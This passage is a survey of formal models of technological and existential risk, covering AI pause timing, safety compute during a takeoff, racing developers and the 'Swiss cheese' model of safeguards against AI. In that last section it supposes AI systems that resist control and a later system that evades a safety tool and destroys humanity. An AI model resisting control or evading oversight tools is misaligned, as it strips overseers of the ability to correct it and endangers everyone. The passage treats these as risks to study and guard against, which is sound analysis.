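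The safest speed depends on how state risk compares with the danger of haste. Suppose that crossing a stretch of technology at speed v, where 1 is today's speed, adds 0.09/v to the cumulative hazard through state risk and 0.01v through the danger of haste. The total is 0.10 at today's speed and reaches its minimum of 0.06 at three times that speed. If 0.09 and 0.01 are swapped, the safest speed is a third of today's. Permanent stagnation is never safest in a world with state risk, but slower progress may be, and a pause of a few years adds only a few years of state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, therefore overstates the case when it quotes the paper's passage on the safest growth rate and concludes that a technological pause merely increases exposure to danger.

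### Science that brings dangers forward

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, studies the same trade-off for biology. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner, but also brings forward the date when terrorists can engineer deadly viruses. If those viruses cannot end civilisation, the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers raise annual mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points. That is about 12 million deaths a year at today's population, well above the forecasts Clancy uses.

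Extinction risk is harder to offset. Faster science lowers it only if science eventually reduces the danger and the acceleration shortens the dangerous period. Suppose science would create the danger in year 20 and the defences that end it in year 70. If science moves 25 percent faster, the danger lasts from year 16 to year 56, or 40 years instead of 50. But Clancy describes a philanthropist who speeds up academic science while AI companies develop the defences on their own schedule. If those defences still arrive in year 70, faster science lengthens the dangerous period to 54 years.

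Where faster science raises extinction risk, the decision to speed it up depends on the value of the future and on whose forecasts to believe. Clancy estimates that subject experts' forecasts of annual extinction risk are 140 times as high as superforecasters'. Under the experts' forecasts, one version of the model favours acceleration only if the long-run future is worth less than about 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, which Clancy leans towards, only someone who valued the future extremely highly would object to faster science.

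### Superintelligence and the people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from a different kind of state risk, the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that cause most of these deaths. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette, because every available path carries some danger.

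He counts only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 years with it if it goes well, because their risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how much life the technology adds, and would be about 33 percent if the technology added only 20 years.

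The choice is usually when to launch the technology, so Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the launch risk over time. The table gives the delay that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive.

| Share of remaining launch risk removed each year | 5% risk if launched now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
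| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the model, a person with 40 years left has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work reduces the launch risk enough to offset that chance. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, launching becomes the better choice once the risk falls to about 19 percent. If it removes only 1 percent a year, the threshold is about 69 percent, because further waiting reduces the risk so little.

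Some of these results change a lot when Bostrom values years of life differently. With a launch risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero if every year of life counts equally. It rises to 29 years if people discount future years at 3 percent a year, but returns to zero if they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and allowing for this caution lengthens most delays somewhat. For many settings, he favours developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

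Bostrom argues against people who think that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. Part of the disagreement is about facts. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain, and in Bostrom's table the best choice is never to launch if the risk is 99 percent and safety work achieves nothing. But it matters at least as much that Bostrom counts only people now alive. He leaves future generations for another analysis and says that the best launch date, all things considered, depends on more than the paper covers.

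Including future generations can make a much longer delay optimal. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the downside of waiting is the annual risk of extinction, which is far lower than the annual risk that a living person dies. Suppose the extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year and superintelligence would eliminate it. If safety work reduces the launch risk by 10 percent a year, it is best to wait until the launch risk is below 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's calculation.

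### Safety research during a takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a much shorter period. It begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts. A company divides its computing power among research that makes its models more capable, research that makes them safer, and services for customers. Three equations describe what happens:

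- Capability: dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε
- Safety knowledge: dS/dt = σ × y(s)
- Hazard rate: λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. It grows faster with more computing power, K, with a larger share of that power, x, going to capability research, and with a higher φ, which rises with capability because better models do research faster. Gan sets ε, the exponent on x, at one half, so halving x slows progress by about 30 percent at any given capability and date. Because computing power doubles every six months, which helps the slower company catch up, halving x delays an 18-month takeoff by only about four months.

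Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by an amount that depends on s, the share of computing power used for safety research. Half of the normal learning would happen even if s were zero, and the other half rises with the square root of s. In the last equation, h is the state risk of having models at a given capability, and k is the step risk of making them more capable. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion.

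Gan assumes that a takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. Half of the cumulative hazard is state risk, and three quarters of it comes in the second half of capability development. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75 percent to 40 percent. This setting is also a judgement, and Gan notes in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

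These settings strongly favor an early pause. Each month of safety research lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent, so a one-month pause at the start removes about 0.11 from a cumulative hazard of 1.39. It adds only about 0.002 through state risk, because early models are not very dangerous. Late in the takeoff, a pause adds more risk than it removes, because the models are then at their most dangerous and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

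Most of the paper examines a way to lower risk without a pause. Gan supposes that customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and that the freed computing power goes to safety research. Raising the safety share from 5 percent to a constant 14.8 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 58 percent. Spending more of that computing power early lowers the chance to 51 percent. Letting the company slow capability research as well lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

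The fall from 75 to 51 percent cuts the cumulative hazard roughly in half. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent, which again cuts the cumulative hazard by about half. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and the underlying dangers stay the same, catastrophe is 98 percent likely at full speed, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers that only to 97 percent. The benefit therefore depends less on the assumed risk than on the assumed productivity of safety research.

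Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because an AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the final state risk instead continued at its full initial rate and declined only as safety research progressed, catastrophe would be more than 99 percent likely even with the larger safety share.

The length of the takeoff matters too, because knowledge accumulates by the month. Gan repeats the calculation for a 36-month takeoff, adjusted so that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. The front-loaded policy then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent instead of 51 percent.

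### Developers who race

In another paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan uses nearly the same equations but replaces the single planner with three competing companies. Each company gains by finishing first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, the race takes 18 months and again has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the companies followed a common limit on capability research that maximised their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be about 4 percent. Without such a limit, requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the risk only to about 54 percent.

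Gan sets the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model is not evidence that real companies would race that fast. The 4 percent figure also depends on safety research staying equally productive for nearly six years. The 51 extra months of learning make every hazard at the end of the takeoff about 80 times smaller. If one company slows down on its own, it achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly slow down.

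*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models whether two competing companies can stop developing a dangerous technology. The hazard comes from developing the technology and not from using it, so it ends once both stop. When the danger is high enough compared with the profits from going further, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, they stop at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may continue forever, making disaster certain. The same thing happens if each company thinks its rival is too likely to be irrational and never stop. Better monitoring can sometimes make things worse, since a company that can quickly detect a rival's decision may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

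*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of competitors, companies race to build human-level AI even though each expects to be worse off for achieving it.

### How assumptions about time drive the advice

| Model | Main cost of waiting | What waiting can achieve | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | More years at each dangerous level of technology | Less danger from haste | Keep growing, often quickly |
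| Clancy | Later income, health and possibly defences | Later arrival of engineered viruses | Depends on the forecasts and the value of the future |
| Bostrom | Deaths of people now alive | A safer launch | A short delay or none in many cases |
| Gan, one company | More months of state risk and poorer service for customers | More safety knowledge | Fund safety research early |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lost profits | An end to the danger, if both companies stop | Stop together when the danger is high |

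Much of the disagreement is about whether safety improves with time or with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results require either that protective measures advance along with everything else or that a planner becomes more careful as people get richer. In Gan's model, a company can learn about safety while its capability research stands still. AI safety research probably depends on both time and technology. Researchers can study existing models during a pause, but some methods may work only on more capable models, which the pause would delay.

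The models also differ on whether the danger comes from having a technology (state risk) or from developing it (step risk). Stopping is safe in Fudenberg and Koh's model because existing technology carries no risk. Gan shows that his own equations can instead favor faster progress. If the state risk is the same at every capability level and there is no step risk, slower progress only prolongs the exposure, because safety knowledge accumulates at the same monthly rate regardless of pace.

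For the same reason, the case for a pause depends on what it stops. If safety research continues, a ban on training more capable AI models removes step risk while it lasts and may reduce that risk afterwards. A ban that also halted safety research would mostly postpone the step, while existing models remained in use.

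## Models of several hazards at once

The models of pausing treat every danger except one as background. Governments and funders have to choose which of many dangers to reduce, and the value of reducing one depends on what happens to the others.

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord considers an extreme case in which humanity faces two independent risks, one of 90 percent and one of 10 percent. Humanity survives both with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent, so total risk is 91 percent. Eliminating the 10 percent risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90 percent. Eliminating the 90 percent risk lowers it by 81 points, to 10 percent. Eliminating the larger risk therefore reduces total risk by 81 times as much, although that risk is only nine times as likely.

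Eliminating only the smaller risk adds so little because the larger risk would destroy most of the same worlds anyway. Once the 90 percent risk is gone, eliminating the 10 percent risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points instead of one. Eliminating both raises it by 91 points, nine more than the sum of the gains from eliminating each alone.

When dangers are independent, their cumulative hazards add, so removing one danger multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor whatever the others are. For a 10 percent risk, the factor is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Removing that risk would raise a 9 percent chance of survival to 10 percent, or a 90 percent chance to 100 percent.

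The same logic applies to small improvements. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, point out that the overall chance of survival is a product of the chances of surviving each risk, while most everyday allocation problems involve maximizing a sum. In Ord's case, taking one percentage point off the 90 percent risk raises overall survival by 0.9 points, while taking one off the 10 percent risk raises it by only 0.1. People given problems of this kind in the study put too little into the risks with the lowest chance of survival.

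The effect shrinks quickly as risks get smaller. With risks of 20 percent and 1 percent, cutting the larger by one percentage point reduces total risk by only about 24 percent more than cutting the smaller by one point. If Ord's 10 percent risk from AI this century and the roughly 7 percent risk from everything else are independent, total risk is 16.3 percent. Eliminating the AI risk lowers it by 9.3 points and eliminating the rest lowers it by 6.3, close to the 10 and 7 points that simple addition would suggest. At that level of risk, how much a given sum of money can reduce each risk probably matters much more than how the risks combine.

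Ord also proposes a rule of thumb that the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to total risk when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. But when risks are large, their relative contributions depend on how they are measured. In the 90 and 10 percent case, the larger risk contributes 9 times as much as the smaller by probability, about 22 times as much by cumulative hazard, and 81 times as much by how far total risk falls when each is removed alone. For risks of a few percent, the three measures give nearly the same ratio.

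### Hazards that come together

Ord's figures change if the two risks are not independent. At one extreme, the smaller catastrophe happens only in worlds where the larger one also happens, and at the other, the two never happen in the same world.

| How the two risks are related | Total risk | Fall from removing the 10% risk | Fall from removing the 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller occurs only with the larger | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |
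| Independent | 91% | 1 point | 81 points |
| Never occur together | 100% | 10 points | 90 points |

Correlation also matters when risks are modest. Two independent risks of 10 percent give a total risk of 19 percent, and removing either lowers it by nine percentage points. If the two events always occur together, the total risk is 10 percent, and removing just one of them leaves it unchanged.

Such overlap often comes from a shared cause. Suppose a war between great powers has a 20 percent chance of happening this century. Nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic could cause extinction only during such a war, and each would then have a 50 percent chance of doing so, independently of the other. Each therefore has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction overall, and the total risk is 15 percent. Eliminating the pandemic danger lowers the total by five points, rather than the nine it would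 if the two 10 percent risks were independent. Halving the chance of war lowers it by 7.5 points, even though war would not appear on a list of direct causes of extinction.

The forum post *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes *The Precipice* and similar work for treating hazards as nearly independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which one is biggest. The war example supports this criticism, since the best target in that example is something that makes several hazards more likely. The example doesn't show that real hazards are strongly correlated, and nobody has the data to measure that correlation for events that have never happened.

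### When averting every catastrophe is a mistake

The models so far consider only how removing a hazard improves the chance of survival. Removing hazards also costs money, and Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can make it wrong to avert every catastrophe, even when averting each one on its own would pass a cost-benefit test.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, catastrophes make the world poorer but don't end it. Consumption grows steadily until a catastrophe strikes and permanently destroys a random share of it. Each type of catastrophe strikes at its own average rate and can strike more than once. Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting one type by w, the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever in exchange. They measure the cost by τ, the share of consumption that a permanent tax would have to take to pay for averting it. A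 project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if w is greater than τ.

The answer also depends on risk aversion, η, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 3, it is worth an eighth as much. Martin and Pindyck convert benefits and costs into units of welfare and derive a rule for values of η above one:

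- Benefit of averting a catastrophe: B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1
- Cost of averting it: K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1
- Avert the set of catastrophes with the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The rule is summarized as "benefits add, costs multiply". Benefits add because each type of catastrophe has its own term in the formula for welfare, and averting it removes that term. Costs multiply because each new tax takes a share of what the earlier taxes have left.

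Their simplest example has two catastrophes, which we can call a plague and a flood. Averting the plague costs 20 percent of consumption and society would pay up to 60 percent. Averting the flood costs 10 percent and society would pay up to 20 percent. Both pass the ordinary test. With η at 3, the rule gives these results, where the last column shows the permanent change in consumption that would be equally good:

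| What society averts | 1 + benefits | Product of (1 + cost) | Ratio | Equivalent consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 times |
| Flood only | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.13 times |
| Plague only | 6.25 | 1.56 | 4.00 | 2.00 times |
| Both | 6.81 | 1.93 | 3.53 | 1.88 times |

Averting only the plague is best. Society would pay 20 percent to avert the flood while it still faces the plague, because a flood would be especially harmful to a society that a plague may already have made poorer. Once the plague is averted, society can expect to be richer and a flood would do less harm, so society would pay only about 4 percent to avert the flood, which is less than the 10 percent cost.

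In general, if society is going to avert the plague, averting the flood as well is worthwhile only if its benefit divided by its cost exceeds 1 plus the benefit of averting the plague. Here the ratio is about 2.4, below the required 6.25. A larger benefit from averting the plague would raise the threshold for every other hazard too.

Choosing the most valuable project first and then adding others one at a time can miss the best set. Martin and Pindyck give an example with one large catastrophe (B = 1, K = 0.5) and two smaller ones (each with B = 0.6, K = 0.25). If society could avert only one, it should choose the large one, which gives a ratio of 1.33. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting only the two smaller ones gives 1.41, the best result available. Finding the best set may therefore require comparing every combination, of which there are 1,024 for ten catastrophes.

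Small catastrophes raise the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many identical catastrophes and would pay up to 2 percent of consumption to avert any one of them, while averting each one costs 1.5 percent. It should avert about 17 of them if η is 2, nine if η is 3 and six if η is 4. Every one would seem worth averting if evaluated alone, but paying to avert a few hundred would leave almost nothing to consume.

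The ordinary test works if η equals one, or if all the projects together are tiny compared with the economy. Even when neither condition holds, society should never pay for a project that costs more than it is worth alone. If partial measures are allowed, halving a catastrophe's frequency brings half of B, and on one natural assumption about costs, the best plan still averts each danger completely or ignores it, with at most one exception.

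### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck then apply the rule to seven real dangers. The estimates for floods, storms and earthquakes draw on a lot of data, but those for terrorism are subjective. They call all the estimates speculative and largely illustrative. For catastrophes that kill people, they treat deaths as equivalent to a much larger loss of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Strikes per century | Average loss per strike | Cost of averting | Worth if η = 2 | Worth if η = 4 |
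|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 16.7% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, leave | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.6% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3.0% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, leave |
| Floods | 17 | 1.0% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 14 | 1.0% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, leave |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.1%, leave | 2.0%, leave |

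Every project is worth more than it costs at both levels of risk aversion (η), but the best set contains only five of the seven when η is 2 and four when η is 4. A climate catastrophe is rare and severe, while bioterrorism in this table is ten times as frequent and much milder. The projects to avert them are worth almost the same when η is 2. Higher risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst losses, so when η is 4 the climate project is worth more than twice as much as the bioterrorism project and replaces it in the best set. If η is high enough, the best set always contains exactly one project.

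Averting all seven hazards is only a small mistake here. By the table's figures, when η is 2, averting the best five is as good as raising consumption by 28 percent, and averting all seven is as good as raising it by 27 percent. When η is 4, the figures are 51 and 48 percent. Doing nothing would be far worse. The ranking also depends on η, which Martin and Pindyck regard as having no single correct value and as a choice for policymakers.

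### Why the two results point in different directions

Removing one danger makes it more valuable to remove the next in Ord's example, but less valuable in Martin and Pindyck's model. Neither calculation is wrong; they differ because they describe different kinds of loss.

Extinction can happen only once, so protection against one fatal danger is wasted if another kills everyone. A catastrophe that only makes the world poorer can be followed by others, and if η is above one, the same proportional loss harms people more when they are already poorer. Averting one such loss therefore reduces the harm from the others.

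Martin and Pindyck's algebra shows the switch. Suppose η is zero, so that a dollar is worth the same to rich and poor, and that a catastrophe will destroy 60 percent of future consumption. Society would give up 30 percent of its present and future consumption to prevent it. If another, unavoidable catastrophe will halve future consumption, society would give up only 20 percent, because there is less to lose. Extinction is the limiting case, since it leaves nothing. When η is above one, the model cannot include extinction, because the welfare loss would be infinite, so Martin and Pindyck have to exclude catastrophes that are too likely to destroy nearly everything.

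Judging projects one at a time therefore leads to approving too many projects against impoverishing catastrophes, and it can lead to rejecting too many against fatal ones. Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks of 70 percent each, and would accept the cost of removing either one only if that raised its chance of survival by at least 30 percentage points. Removing one raises the chance from 9 to 30 percent, a gain of 21 points, so each project fails the test on its own. Removing both raises it to 100 percent, a gain of 91 points, which exceeds the 60 needed to justify the two projects together.

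Many real dangers partly fit each model. A pandemic might kill one person in a hundred or everyone, and the same laboratories and vaccines would help in both cases. Large costs also compound regardless of what the money buys, so a society that paid for every promising defense against extinction could still impoverish itself.

### Four safeguards against AI

Humanity must avoid every one of Ord's hazards to survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe the reverse arrangement, in which humanity survives AI if any one of four safeguards holds:

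- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make them extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of those systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

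This is a "Swiss cheese" model, safety engineers' term for layers of protection that each have holes. An accident happens only when something passes through a hole in every layer. Cappelen and colleagues' definition of failing to survive includes extinction, near-extinction and people losing the ability to direct their own lives. It does not include a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

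The estimated chance of destruction is the product of the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the layers before it have failed. The table shows some of the sets of opinions considered.

| Opinion | Technical plateau holds | Ban holds | Alignment holds | Oversight holds | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
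| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to hold as the pessimist does, but their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of more than 6,500. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures because every safeguard faces serious difficulties. Heavy investment and rapid progress are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, though each country would have a reason to defect. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources or resist control. Oversight depends on fallible people, shutdown switches and monitoring tools.

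Oversight is especially demanding over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues want humanity to survive. If oversight fails with a probability of 0.1 percent a year, it has about a 5 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years. An even chance would require an annual risk of about 0.023 percent. They also expect danger and safety to advance at uneven rates, so that even a mostly safe world would repeatedly go through periods when a new capability exceeded the available defenses.

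Because any one safeguard is enough to prevent destruction, improving one is worth most when the others are weak. Halving one safeguard's chance of failure from 50 to 25 percent lowers the risk of destruction by about 3 points if the other three each fail half the time, and by about 18 points if they each fail 90 percent of the time. Success with one safeguard is therefore a reason to spend less on the rest, whereas success against one of Ord's hazards is a reason to spend more on the others.

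### When safeguards fail together

The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is the product of four failure chances of one half, which is correct if the four layers fail independently. If the same circumstances make all four fail, the chance of destruction is 50 percent, because the failure of one guarantees the failure of the others. In an intermediate case, the first layer might fail 50 percent of the time, and the next three might fail 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time when the layers before them have failed. The chance of destruction is then about 17 percent.

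The formula uses each layer's chance of failure after the earlier ones have failed, so it doesn't assume independence. It would be a mistake to estimate each layer's chance of failure in isolation and put those figures into the formula. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four layers as structurally independent but acknowledge overlap. For example, an AI system in strategic conflict with humanity would be hard to align and to oversee.

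Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that this overlap should raise the estimate even for someone with no opinion about any layer. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so some methods of oversight need an aligned AI system and are unavailable once alignment has failed. If half of oversight's 50 percent chance of success comes from such methods, its chance after alignment fails is only 25 percent, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent. Grossi then adds methods that depend on a successful ban, which leaves only one of three kinds of method available after both alignment and the ban fail. If the three kinds contribute equally to oversight's chance of success, the risk is about 10.4 percent.

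These exact numbers deserve little confidence. They come from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor one over another, and Grossi notes that the principle is controversial. The result depends on how many possibilities one lists. If there were four equally likely kinds of oversight and only one needed aligned AI, the risk would be about 7.8 percent. Grossi's argument is more useful as a warning against assigning "50 percent" to oversight without first imagining a world in which alignment has already failed.

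Trying to build one safeguard can also damage another. Grossi imagines that an accident prompts a ban and that funding for AI research dries up. Someone eventually develops a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. Suppose an attempted ban has a 30 percent chance of holding, but if it doesn't hold, the chance that oversight fails rises from 50 to 70 percent. If the technical plateau and alignment each fail half the time, the risk of destruction is 12.5 percent without the attempt and 12.25 percent with it, so a safeguard that looks valuable on its own barely reduces the risk.

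Cappelen and colleagues describe an effect in the other direction, where work on oversight makes a ban less likely. In their scenario, a safety tool stops an AI system that would have destroyed a small city. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and a later system evades the tool and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further research. They conclude that some safety work should prepare to turn accidents into support for a ban. In their replies to critics, they say they do not favor causing accidents or allowing them to happen.

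### Futures the model leaves out

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that humanity might survive in a way not on the list. For instance, there might be many extremely powerful AI systems, some of them hostile and outside human control, but none able to destroy humanity because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight, but their arguments against oversight are mostly about people failing to control AI and don't obviously apply to this case.

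Adding a layer called "anything else" does not help much, since nobody can estimate the probability of futures they have not imagined. In Grossi's example, the risk starts at 6.25 percent, and a fifth layer with a 50 percent chance of holding halves it to about 3.1 percent. If that layer actually contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50 percent chance, the risk is 0.4 percent, about an eighth of that estimate.

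Dung therefore treats the model as an upper bound on the risk. The more common method starts from particular ways AI might destroy humanity and estimates how likely each one is. It can miss routes to destruction, so it gives a lower bound. Using both methods would give a range, and a lower bound above the upper bound would show that at least one estimate was wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that their figure is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. They think an unlisted reason is possible but fairly unlikely. The comparison favors the model, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues are also willing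 to add a balance among AI systems as a fifth survival story, but they note that such systems might fight instead of bargaining.

The upper bound holds only if the figures for the listed safeguards are not too optimistic and humanity is safe whenever one of the safeguards holds. The second condition is doubtful if catastrophe can build up slowly.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt, large event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, causes extinction or an irreversible decline. Ord has this kind of event in mind when he writes that an existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. On the accumulative route, smaller harms wear society down until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

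Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain the accumulative route. A small fault spreads through a network and grows as other parts react to it. If the network is already close to a critical threshold, the fault can tip all of it into a different state. A trading error, for example, can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets. Kasirzadeh focuses on economic, political and military systems because trouble in each affects the others.

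Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into homes through networked appliances. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and pervasive surveillance has worn away trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems threatens humanity's existence on its own, but together they leave society unable to withstand a further shock. The scenario illustrates how such a collapse could happen but is not evidence of how likely it is.

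A list of separate hazards handles combined failures badly, because each failure alone would pose no existential risk. Suppose society relies on five systems and collapses if at least three fail in the same period. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 5.8 percent. Making one system completely reliable lowers that by 3.1 percentage points, and securing a second lowers it by another 1.9. If each system instead has an 80 percent chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 94 percent. Securing one system then lowers it by 12 points, and securing a second lowers it by another 31. Each further repair therefore reduces the risk by less in a fairly robust society and by more in a fragile one.

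Connections between systems raise the chance of collapse. If the five systems, each with a 20 percent chance of failure, always fail together, the chance of collapse is 20 percent instead of 5.8 percent. Correlation raises the total risk when a catastrophe requires several failures at once, as it does here and with the four safeguards, but it lowered the total in Ord's example because either catastrophe was enough to end everything.

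*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh, 2025) uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticize the four-safeguard model. Under that model, humanity is safe if AI reaches a technical plateau, meaning that it stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful. But institutions could still build ordinary AI into finance, government and the military until these sectors were dangerously fragile. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank planning or controlling it.

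On this route, accidents are also less likely to prompt a ban. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so their difficulties did not lead to stricter rules even as the whole system weakened. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the resilience of the whole system, as central banks now do when they test how banks would cope with a sudden shock. She also doubts that a precautionary principle would prompt action in time, because each new use of AI adds so little risk.

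Cappelen and colleagues reply that their horizon of thousands of years already covers slow catastrophes. If fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over several centuries, they would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so by definition there would have been no technical plateau.

This fixes the definition but makes the probabilities harder to estimate. Suppose someone thinks AI progress has a 50 percent chance of stalling for scientific reasons, and that one in five of the stalled worlds would slowly collapse. On the reply's definition, the chance of a technical plateau is 40 percent instead of 50. If each of the other three layers still has a 50 percent chance of failing, the risk of destruction rises from 6.25 to 7.5 percent.

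But those layers may offer little protection in the worlds that collapse slowly. Alignment and oversight, as Cappelen and colleagues define them, guard against AI systems whose goals would lead them to destroy humanity, and the systems in a slow collapse need not have such goals. A ban on extremely powerful AI would not affect these systems either. If none of the three layers helps, the slow collapses add 10 percentage points, bringing the risk to about 16 percent.

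## Arguments about partial losses and whole trajectories

Futures without an existential catastrophe could still differ greatly in how good they are. A society might decline slowly without collapsing, or become rich and stable but deeply unjust. Most of the models above account only for whether humanity survives. Bostrom's maxipok, a rule of thumb for maximizing the chance of an "OK" future, meaning one without existential catastrophe, is the clearest example of judging actions by a single goal.

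Suppose one policy gives a 90 percent chance of an OK future worth 100 units, and another gives an 89 percent chance of an OK future worth 110. Someone following maxipok would choose the first policy, even though the second has a higher expected value, about 98 units compared with 90.

### Reasons for a single goal

Bostrom defends the rule mainly by appealing to the size of the loss. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction would also end a history that could last another billion years.

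A single goal also helps direct scarce altruism. Bostrom worries that people will spread their efforts over many projects that feel good but achieve little. He thinks that even if a project saved a billion lives, its indirect effect on existential risk would almost certainly matter more than saving those lives.

Bostrom's other argument depends less on huge numbers. People may be badly wrong about what makes a future good, so it is valuable to preserve humanity's ability to learn more and change course. Any existential catastrophe would destroy that ability. Bostrom therefore suggests aiming for a trajectory with a high chance of avoiding catastrophe, rather than a condition that people could merely sustain for some time. He already evaluates whole trajectories, but maxipok only distinguishes those that avoid existential catastrophe from those that don't.

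### The future as an area under a curve

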